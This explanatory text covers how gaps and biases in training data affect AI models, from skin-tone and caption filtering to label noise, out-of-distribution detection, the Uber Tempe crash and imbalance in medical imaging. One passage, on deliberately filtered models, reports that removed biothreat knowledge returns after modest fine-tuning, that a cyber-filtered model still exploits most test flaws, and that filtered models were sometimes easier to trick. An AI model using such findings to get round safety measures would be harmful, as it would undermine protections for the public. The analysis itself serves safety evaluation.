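Dermatologists classify skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. The Fitzpatrick 17k collection (Groh et al., 2021) has 16,577 images from two online atlases of skin disease. Types I and II account for 7,755 of them, types III and IV for 6,089, and types V and VI for 2,168, or 13%. Many other collections do not record skin tone, so the share of their images that shows dark skin is unknown. King's Health Partners (2026), a group of London hospitals and a university, says that skin-cancer models often perform better on lighter skin, probably because most of their training images show it.

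### What filters discard

Raw web data contain a lot of junk, so people who build data sets filter them. One common rule keeps only pictures with English captions. The language of a caption depends heavily on where the photographer lives, so this rule affects which places the pictures come from, even though it is based only on captions.

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured the harm the rule does. They trained vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with captions and can then classify a new picture by checking which of several labels fits it best. One version trained only on pairs with English captions, and another on pairs from the whole world. A third trained on the same worldwide pictures, with every caption machine-translated into English. Each version trained on 10 billion pairs, and the researchers repeated each run three times.

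Comparing the English-only version with the translated one mostly isolates the effect of the pictures, since both learn from English text.

| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household items from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects from six regions | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and the cathedral of São Paulo for a basilica in Montreal. It correctly identified 62.4% of household items from the richest homes and 29.9% from the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on pictures from around the world narrowed the gap to 27.4 points but lowered the score on ImageNet. Most builders look at that score, which helps explain why the English-only rule became so popular.

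The gain is much larger for landmarks than for objects because a landmark's name is an arbitrary fact. A model can't learn the name of a tower in Tehran from pictures of other towers, but a stove in Malawi has something in common with stoves elsewhere, so training on those stoves helps a model recognize it.

Builders also filter for quality. They can use CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to score how well each caption fits its picture, then discard the pairs with low scores. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English pairs that had passed such a filter with a random sample of 5 billion English pairs. They also tried their own filter, a classifier that separates matching from mismatched pairs. On standard Western tests, the average error was 23.2% with the random sample, 22.1% with the CLIP filter and 23.4% with the classifier. On six tests of cultural diversity, both filters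 raised the average error, from 49.5% with the random sample to 55.0% with the CLIP filter and 61.8% with the classifier.

Wang and colleagues conclude that quality filters reduce the diversity of the data. That is right on average, but the effect varies widely between tests. More than four-fifths of the increase in error under the CLIP filter comes from three tests of identifying where a photograph was taken. The filter raised the error in naming household items, everyday objects and landmarks by only one or two points. Their own classifier lowered the error on household items from 49.4% to 47.1% but raised it on landmarks from 44.2% to 70.2%. So the damage seems to fall mainly on knowledge of particular places, much as it did with the English rule.

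Many of the gaps probably arise because the filter, CLIP, is itself a trained model. If its training data included few examples of a certain festival or dish, CLIP may give a low score to an accurate caption for it. The filter then removes the image and its caption, and the next model trained on the data has the same gap.

Text filters often use fixed limits, and Shen and colleagues point out that the same limits work unevenly across languages. For example, a filter might discard pages with implausibly long words. Thai does not put spaces between words, so a filter that splits text at spaces will treat a whole Thai clause as one word and discard the page.

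### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Most of the data sets discussed so far take their labels from existing captions. Others start with a list of labels that someone draws up, and that list can itself be lopsided. Shankar and colleagues' helpers in Hyderabad could not find pictures from their own communities for some labels, including "infielder", a baseball position, and "Captain America".

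Wrong labels do more harm than missing ones when the errors fall unevenly. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of X-rays from groups A and B, and a program reads the doctors' reports to decide which patients were ill. It never calls a healthy patient ill, but it misses a share m of the ill ones, and m differs between the groups. If p(x) is the true probability that a patient with image x is ill, the labels teach the model

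$$P(\text{label} = \text{ill} \mid x, g) = p(x)\,(1 - m_g)$$

where g is the group. Take an image for which p(x) is 0.6. If the program misses 5% of the ill patients in A, the model learns 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If it misses 25% in B, the model learns 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the score above which the system reports a finding, the model flags the patient in A and passes the one in B as healthy. The two are equally likely to be ill, and the data set has as many X-rays from one group as from the other.

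This requires the model to tell the groups apart, which is easy for age and sex in a chest X-ray. If it cannot, it learns a blend of the two rates and errs equally in both groups. More data of the same kind would not help, because the extra labels would contain the same errors. An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem either if its labels came from the same program, because those labels would count many of the missed patients in B as correct answers.

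In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, a 2025 study for the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues used two sets of labels for the same 243,331 chest X-rays. CheXpert produced one set by applying fixed rules to the wording of the radiologists' reports, and a large language model produced the other by reading the same reports. The researchers trained four kinds of image classifier with each set and compared false positive rates between groups.

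With the better labels, the error gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 shrank by 35% to 46%. The gap between Black and White patients shrank by 18% to 24%, for example from 7.1 percentage points to 5.4 in an ordinary network. The gap between women and men started at only 1.5 to 2 points and fell by 26% on average. Reports on very old patients tend to mention more conditions, so fixed rules can produce more errors on them, which may be why the age gap shrank most.

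The number of patients from each group did not change, so it cannot account for the improvement. This is good evidence that labels matter separately from representation, with two reservations. First, the classifiers were meant to pick out X-rays with no finding, so a "false positive" here is probably an ill patient classified as healthy, though the abstract is not explicit about this. Second, it is unclear from the abstract which labels Khosravi and colleagues used for testing. If they tested each classifier against the same kind of labels it had trained on, part of the improvement could come from the change in test labels rather than from a better classifier. Even with the improvement, about three-quarters of the gap between Black and White patients remained.

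### Gaps that builders make on purpose

The effect of an accidental gap is hard to measure because developers rarely have a copy of the data without the gap. Developers who remove material on purpose often still have the full version. They usually remove it to keep a model from helping people do harm, especially if they publish the model's weights, since nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

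In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Pretraining, the long first stage, used 500 billion tokens of general text, and a shorter second stage used 50 billion tokens with more specialised material. The simplest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. When a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the second stage, it cleared nearly half of them, so a word list removes a good deal of ordinary science along with its target.

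A model can beat chance on the standard test without knowing the subject. Each question has four answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, while their results in unrelated subjects did not drop.

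The effect of filtering also lasted through further training. Developers can train a finished model to suppress a subject, but earlier methods of this kind usually failed after a few hundred further training steps or fewer. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. Suppressed knowledge is presumably still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so a determined user with enough text could train a model beyond that point.

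The filtered models could still use such information when it was given to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. They had learned reading comprehension from the other 90% of the text, and that skill works on a passage about any subject.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to misinform the models, rather than just leave them ignorant, by adding deliberately false documents about the same subjects. They expected this to lower the scores further, but it often raised them. They guess that text resembling biology writing taught the models enough vocabulary to exploit hints in the questions. If so, even false material related to a missing subject can help a model appear to know that subject.

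Filtering also seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small set of documents, so removing them removes the fact, whereas it can learn rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost anywhere because neither requires precise knowledge. This explanation fits the results for both facts and behaviour.

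Hacking skill is a harder case because it overlaps with ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and programming interface, and said it would publish the model's weights by 4 November. Because the weights would be public, Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

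The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. It is a weak safeguard, because a user who wants to attack software still gets a far stronger tool than the previous model.

There are two likely reasons, and Moonshot's comparison cannot separate them. One is that a model can learn much of this skill from the remaining data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot kept its general coding tasks. Finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding the program, so practice at writing and repairing code should help. A model can't learn the name of a tower in Tehran from the rest of the data in this way.

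The other reason is timing. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the first document onwards. According to Maier, the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3, and Moonshot removed security data from a middle stage of training and from the later stage in which the model is trained on tasks. The new model therefore kept whatever the base had already learned about security.

Z.ai, another Chinese company, took the opposite approach and added data and practice tasks that rewarded its GLM-5.3 model for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, this skill improved with training, as the company intended, but the model also became better at building attacks than its designers had expected. Security data clearly matter to these skills. Someone would have to train a capable model from scratch on code without the security material, then give it the same test, to find out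 how much of the skill comes from ordinary code.

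## Categories and situations the training set never contained

An ordinary classifier gives every input a label from its fixed list, even if the input belongs to a category that its builders removed on purpose or never collected. A classifier trained only on clothing, for example, labels an umbrella as some kind of garment.

### Why a classifier must pick a label it knows

Suppose a classifier learns from pictures of the handwritten digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Its last layer has five outputs, each giving the score for one digit. It has no output for 7, whereas the network that failed to copy odd numbers had an output that could have produced the missing 1.

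Someone now shows it a 7, and the five scores come out as 1.0, 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here s<sub>k</sub> is the score for label k, and e is about 2.718. Raising e to the power of each score gives a positive number, and dividing each of these numbers by their total makes them add up to 1.

| Label | Score | e to that power | Probability | Probability if every score doubles |
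|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 72% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 6% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 8% | 1% |

The classifier labels the picture a 2 with 72% confidence. Its probabilities for the five digits it was trained on always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for any other digit. At best, the 72% means that 2 is the most likely answer if the picture shows one of those five digits.

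Doubling the scores keeps their order but raises the confidence to 96%, because softmax depends on the gaps between scores. A label with a 2-point lead is about 7 times as probable as the runner-up, and one with a 4-point lead is about 55 times as probable.

### Higher confidence further from the data

In many common networks, the scores grow in this way as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks of ReLUs, units that output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each one every score is a straight-line function of the input.

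Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Past some point it stays in a single region for good, and there

$$s_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where v<sub>k</sub> and a<sub>k</sub> are fixed numbers for label k in that region. The label with the largest v<sub>k</sub> · x pulls further ahead as α grows, so its probability approaches 100%. The proof only needs the labels to have different v<sub>k</sub>, which they nearly always do. If all the constants in the network are zero, doubling every pixel value doubles every score, which is the step from 72% to 96%.

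Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to real pictures. Hein and his co-authors therefore also ran tests, in which a network trained on all ten digits had an average confidence of 99% on new digits, 82% on letters and 65% on pictures of clothing. Part of the 82% is reasonable because some letters, such as O and I, look like digits, but clothing does not. The average on random noise was only 46%, but multiplying the noise by about 1.5 typically raised the confidence to 99.9%. After the researchers brought the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on nearly all of these images.

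A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each of its scores is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score is close to 0, so softmax gives the labels nearly equal probabilities, or about 20% each for the five digits. High confidence far from the data is therefore an inductive bias of the ReLU design.

### Rejecting an input by its confidence or energy

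The simplest way to let a classifier answer "none of these" is to set a confidence threshold. The classifier reports its top label only if that label's probability is above the threshold, and otherwise it abstains, perhaps by passing the case to a person. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as asking a person, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. This works if 90% confidence means being right 90% of the time, but the classifier had no training examples from which to learn how confident to be about a 7.

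Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test inputs pass. They then measure the false positive rate, which here is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass and get a label. With a threshold of 70%, the 7 in the example would pass and be labeled a 2.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this approach confuses doubt about which label fits with doubt about whether any label fits. A photograph of a familiar dog beside a familiar bicycle may get low confidence because two labels fit. When the researchers compared familiar pictures of this kind with unfamiliar ones, the usual scores ranked a random pair correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unfamiliar pictures also often pass as familiar. Across 14 image models, four methods based on the output scores, including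 the confidence threshold, had an average false positive rate above 60%.

One of those four methods is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for confidence:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The system treats inputs with lower energy as more familiar and rejects those whose energy is too high. The idea is to keep information that softmax discards. Adding 5 to all five scores in the digit example leaves the confidence at 72% but lowers the energy from −3.3 to −8.3. In one of Liu's examples, a familiar picture and a picture of a house number had confidences of 100% and 99%, but their energies were −11.2 and −7.1. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, switching from confidence to energy cut the average false positive rate from 51% to 33%.

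Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. That seems too strong, because the usual loss depends only on the gaps between scores and does not fix their overall level. Any difference in energy is then a by-product of training and may not appear for a given kind of input. Energy also fails in the case Hein studied, because doubling the scores for the 7 lowers its energy from −3.3 to −6.0 and so makes it look more familiar.

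### Measuring the distance from the training examples

Another group of methods ignores the final scores and looks at the features, the numbers that the last hidden layer passes on. The builder runs the training examples through the network, records the average features μ<sub>c</sub> for each category c, and measures how much the features vary within categories. That variation goes into a table called the covariance matrix, Σ. For a new input with features z, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category (strictly, its square) is

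$$d(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

With a single feature, this distance is the squared gap between the input and the class average, divided by the variance. If pictures of the digit 2 average 10 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 2, an input at 16 has a distance of 6²/2² = 9. The system rejects inputs whose distance is above a limit.

Using distance to detect a new category fails when the network has not learned the features that set that category apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance measure ranked a dog as less familiar than a picture from a known category only 53.7% of the time. Presumably the features that distinguish a cat from a plane or a truck are also true of a dog, so the network could classify its training pictures without learning what separates cats from dogs.

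Networks also have many features that don't help detect a particular gap in the training data. When the researchers used examples of the unfamiliar pictures to select the most useful features, the ranking improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best on one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others, so a builder who doesn't know what is missing cannot choose them in advance.

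Recent tests of methods for detecting unfamiliar images found high error rates. *RankOOD* (2025) reports average false positive rates on small pictures of 53% for a confidence threshold, 71% for the Mahalanobis distance and 49% for a "relative" version of that distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tried 21 methods on eight strong classifiers. Their unfamiliar images were 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that had one of its thousand labels but showed something else, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". The best combination of method and classifier, which used a relative Mahalanobis distance, accepted 64.4% of them as familiar.

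These pictures are unusually hard because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had missed them. On 11 older sets of unfamiliar images, the best method for one of the same classifiers accepted between 1.2% and 48.2% of the images. So the methods work well on inputs that look nothing like the known categories but badly on inputs that closely resemble them. Those similar inputs can be the dangerous ones, for example when a rare disease resembles a common one.

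Even a good method produces many false alarms when unfamiliar pictures are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar pictures rejects the other 495. If the false positive rate is 64.4%, meaning that the system accepts that share of the unfamiliar pictures, it rejects about 36 of them, and only one rejection in 15 is correct. A method that caught 99 of the 100 unfamiliar pictures would still reject five familiar pictures for every unfamiliar one.

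### Training with stand-in outliers

Builders can also show the classifier some unfamiliar inputs during training. They collect stand-in outliers, such as letters for the digit classifier, and add a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average loss on known examples} + \lambda \times \text{average over outliers of } \Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Big)$$

K is the number of labels, and λ sets how much weight the outliers get. The new term is smallest when every label gets the same probability, so training pushes the classifier toward assigning each digit a probability of 20% when the input is a letter. A confidence threshold can then reject the letter.

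In early tests, Liu and colleagues used stand-ins from a collection of 80 million small web pictures and cut the average false positive rate to 8.5% with this method and to 3.3% with a version that trains on energy. But success depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the inputs that arrive later. Hein and colleagues used random noise as the stand-in for their digit network. The best version of this training cut the network's confidence on clothing from 65% to 24%, but on letters only from 82% to 75%.

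Adding an explicit "other" label has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in "other" but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training on outliers can also have a drawback. In a separate test, training a classifier to be unsure about them lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of categories it knew, and a builder may prefer a model that recognises a blurred cat to one that rejects it.

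Vision-language models can use names as stand-ins instead of pictures. The system compares a picture with the names of the known categories and with a list of other names, then computes

$$s(x) = \frac{\text{total match with known names}}{\text{total match with known names} + \text{total match with other names}}$$

and rejects the picture if the result is low. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this on their 655 images with eight models.

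| List of other names | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None (best method using only known names) | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike the known categories | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each known category, written by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% |

The method in the last row requires knowing the answers beforehand, so it is not usable. It does show that these models can distinguish most of the objects once they are given the right names. The hard part is anticipating what is missing, and a builder who could do that could often collect examples of it instead.

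### The Tempe crash

Recognising that an input is unfamiliar helps only if the system then responds sensibly. In 2018 the software in an Uber test car repeatedly used its label for unknown objects in the seconds before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

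At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and had working street lights. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software approached at about 45 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted the object's path from its label and its earlier positions.

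| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
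| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The wrong labels were failures of recognition, which is the part of a driving system that usually learns from examples. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. People pushing bicycles across a road at night may have been rare in its training set, but this is a guess, because the investigators did not trace the labels to the training data.

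Much of the rest of the failure came from the software's design. Uber's engineers had it assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds as she walked steadily across the road, and her positions would have shown where she was going, whatever the label. Either a better classifier or a rule that kept the old positions would have helped.

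Other design decisions removed the remaining protection. To avoid hard braking for false alarms, Uber had the software wait one second after detecting an emergency. If full braking within its limits could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to make the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two radar systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system prevented the collision in 17, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

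Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training course covered the situation. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The crash involved a foreseeable situation that the engineers had left out of the software's rules, and more driving data alone would not have changed those rules.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They found that Uber's weak safety management and operator oversight, a drug-impaired pedestrian's crossing of the road, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing also contributed.

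After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber also removed the one-second wait. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### Robotaxis in construction zones and floods

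In July 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. In April six of its cars had passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix without recognising them, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, attributes the problem to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Waymo's remedy addressed both causes and also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. The filing does not mention training data, so it is evidence that the system could not handle some situations, but not that particular examples were missing from its training set.

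An earlier recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but kept going. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it stopped its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This is a cruder way to abstain, but it doesn't require the car to recognise the flood.

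## Groups that are present but rare

Some rare cases in training data come from particular groups of people, such as patients with dark skin or speakers of a regional dialect, whereas floods and freeway construction zones are rare for every driver. A model can learn something about these groups because the training set includes them, but it often makes more mistakes on them than on everyone else. This happens in face recognition and medical imaging. Medical images allow controlled experiments because researchers can change who is in the training set and keep most other things the same.

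### How a group's share enters the loss

If the training examples fall into groups, the average loss over them is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{R}(w) = \sum_{g} \pi_g\,\hat{R}_g(w)$$

Here π<sub>g</sub> is the share of the examples that belong to group g, and R̂<sub>g</sub>(w) is the average loss within that group.

A model's overall error rate weights each group by its share of the data, so it can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a model gets 2% of cases wrong in a group that makes up 95% of the data, and 20% wrong in a group that makes up the other 5%. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%.

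The groups' shares also determine how much an improvement in each group lowers the average error. Cutting the larger group's error from 2% to 1% lowers the average by 0.95 percentage points. For the same gain, a builder would have to cut the smaller group's error from 20% to 1%.

Things get worse for the smaller group if one setting has to serve everybody. Take a model that consists of a single number a, where the best value is 0 for the larger group and 10 for the smaller one. With squared loss, the average is

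$$0.95\,a^2 + 0.05\,(a-10)^2$$

This is lowest where its slope, 1.9a + 0.1(a − 10), equals zero, which is at a = 0.5. Other shares give other compromises.

| Smaller group's share | Value that training settles on | Loss for the larger group | Loss for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Collecting twice as much data with the same shares would give 0.5 again. (If the loss were the size of the difference instead of its square, training would give exactly 0, and the smaller group would have no effect on the result.) Balancing the data helps the smaller group here but makes the result much worse for the larger group.

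### Having few examples to learn from

A large network can avoid this compromise if the input shows which group a case belongs to. It can answer 0 for one group and 10 for the other, so reducing the loss on one no longer increases it on the other. But it still has to learn the answer 10 from examples.

Suppose the right answers in each group scatter around that group's best value with a standard deviation of 5, and the model estimates each value by averaging the group's examples. The typical error of an average over n examples is 5/√n. In a training set of 1,000, the larger group has 950 examples and a typical error of 0.16, while the smaller group has 50 examples and a typical error of 0.71. The error depends on the number of examples in a group, whatever the group's share of the data. Twenty times as much data with the same shares would give the smaller group 1,000 examples and reduce its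 typical error to 0.16.

The smaller group can also benefit from the larger group's examples if much the same rule holds for both. If the best values were 0 and 0.1, a single average over all 1,000 examples would typically miss the smaller group's value by about 0.18, compared with 0.71 for an average over its own 50 examples. This probably happened with the employment data that Ceccon and colleagues used.

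A group's low share of the training data does harm when the group needs different answers from the others and the model either cannot tell the groups apart or has too few examples of the rare one. Adding more data in the same proportions helps only with the shortage of examples.

### Chest X-rays with different shares of women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment on how a group's share of the training data affects performance, reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. From 112,120 chest X-rays published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and labelled for 14 conditions, such as pneumonia, hernia and a collapsed lung, they built training sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They made sure that the images of men and of women included equally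 many cases of each disease, because otherwise a network could do badly on women simply from having seen few ill ones.

The researchers trained a network on each mix and tested it on men and women separately. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits of the data. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the network scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

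Networks trained on X-rays of only one sex did worse on the other. Larrazabal and colleagues found the same with two other network designs and with a second collection of X-rays. When one sex made up only 25% of the training set, the networks also did significantly worse on that sex, averaged over the 14 diseases, than they did after balanced training. But for either sex, results after balanced training did not differ significantly from results after training on that sex alone.

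That last result is evidence against the single-value explanation, in which balancing the groups raised the larger group's loss from 0.25 to 25. These networks seem to have been flexible enough to fit both sexes. Replacing half of the images of women with images of men did not measurably worsen performance on women, so the network apparently learned much of what it needed for women from the images of men. The problem at a 25% share was more likely that the network had too few examples of whatever differs between the sexes.

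"Not significant" does not rule out a small negative effect. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues, 2022) also describes the harm from imbalance in these results as not large.

### A COVID-19 test that found no effect of sex

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues ran a similar experiment on COVID-19. They trained networks to distinguish X-rays of COVID-19 patients from X-rays of healthy people, of people with other kinds of pneumonia, or of both. They tried 11 mixes of men and women, from 0% to 100% men in steps of 10%, each with 700 COVID-19 images and 700 others. Average accuracy was between 97.0% and 98.9% for every mix, and they concluded that the sex ratio had no clear influence.

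This evidence is weaker than it looks. The accuracy figures are for each mix as a whole, so they could hide a gap between the sexes, as the 2.9% above does. The researchers also varied the sex ratio only among the COVID-19 patients, and kept the comparison patients at half men and half women. When all the COVID-19 patients were men, a network could rule out the disease in any woman by recognising that she was a woman. That mix had the highest accuracy in two of the three tasks.

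The COVID-19 images also came from one hospital group and the other images from a different collection. A network that had learned to tell the two sources apart would score well whatever the mix of patients.

When researchers trained networks on one age band at a time, accuracy fell as the test patients' ages moved away from the training band, though it mostly stayed above 90%. The bands ranged from 1,496 COVID-19 images for patients in their sixties to about 100 for those over 80, so the effects of age and of the number of examples can't be fully separated.

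### Brain scans that are harder to read in men

In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained a network on brain scans of 432 people, 126 of whom had Alzheimer's disease, with women and men matched in number, age and diagnosis. Despite this matching, the network recognised 84% of the women with the disease and 71% of the men. It also correctly cleared 91% of healthy women and 87% of healthy men.

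The men were not at an earlier stage of the disease than the women, since two standard clinical scores showed no significant difference between the sexes and a third showed only weak differences among the patients. But maps of the brain regions that had influenced the network's decisions varied more among men than among women. Earlier research had also found that brain tissue shrinks faster in women and that men withstand more of the underlying damage before they show symptoms. The signs of the disease may therefore be less uniform in men, which would make their scans harder to classify.

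Part of any group's error comes from having too few examples, which more examples would fix. Another part arises because some ill and healthy people have images that look alike, and adding more images of the same kind won't remove it. Giving each group the same number of examples can at most equalise the first part. In this study the first part was probably still large, because accuracy fell sharply when the researchers halved the training set. More scans might help the men more than the women, since a varied pattern takes more examples to learn.

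The size of the gap is uncertain because each test set had only 18 people with Alzheimer's disease, about nine of each sex. The researchers averaged results over 50 training runs, but those runs reused the same few hundred people, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty that the gap would appear in new patients.

### X-ray models that learn from images and reports

Vision-language models can also learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of captions. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, which was trained on MIMIC, a Boston hospital's collection.

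On 666 X-rays from another hospital, CheXzero ranked patients about as well as radiologists, or better, for three findings, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But how often it missed these findings varied more between groups than it did for the radiologists. In MIMIC, it wrongly labeled ill patients healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and it made this error more often for Black women than for women or Black patients overall.

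The number of images from each group explains little of the difference in how often ill patients were wrongly classified as healthy. Women made up 48% of the MIMIC images. Patients aged 18 to 40 had 49,353 images and those over 80 had 53,935, yet the gap in this error rate between the two age groups was especially large. Among women, it was about 20 percentage points.

A better clue is that the groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms. This pattern can arise when illness is more common in some groups than in others. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. In a group where half the patients are ill, someone with the shadow has an 80% chance of being ill. In a group where one in ten is ill, the chance is about 31%. With a threshold of 50%, a model that has learned both figures perfectly will flag the first patient as ill and pass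 the second as healthy.

CheXzero had the information to do something like this. Yang and colleagues could predict a patient's age group, sex and race from its internal features, with AUCs of 0.94 for ages 18 to 40, 0.92 for women and 0.78 for Black patients, while radiologists did only slightly better than chance on race. Disease rates also differed between the groups in MIMIC. The study does not settle whether these differences caused CheXzero's gaps. If they did, adding more images of young patients would not close the gap. Lowering the threshold for them would, but it would also cause more false alarms.

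CheXzero had smaller gaps than an ordinary network trained on labels when tested on MIMIC images, but generally larger ones on images from other hospitals. So learning from reports does not eliminate the gaps, but it is not clearly worse than learning from labels.

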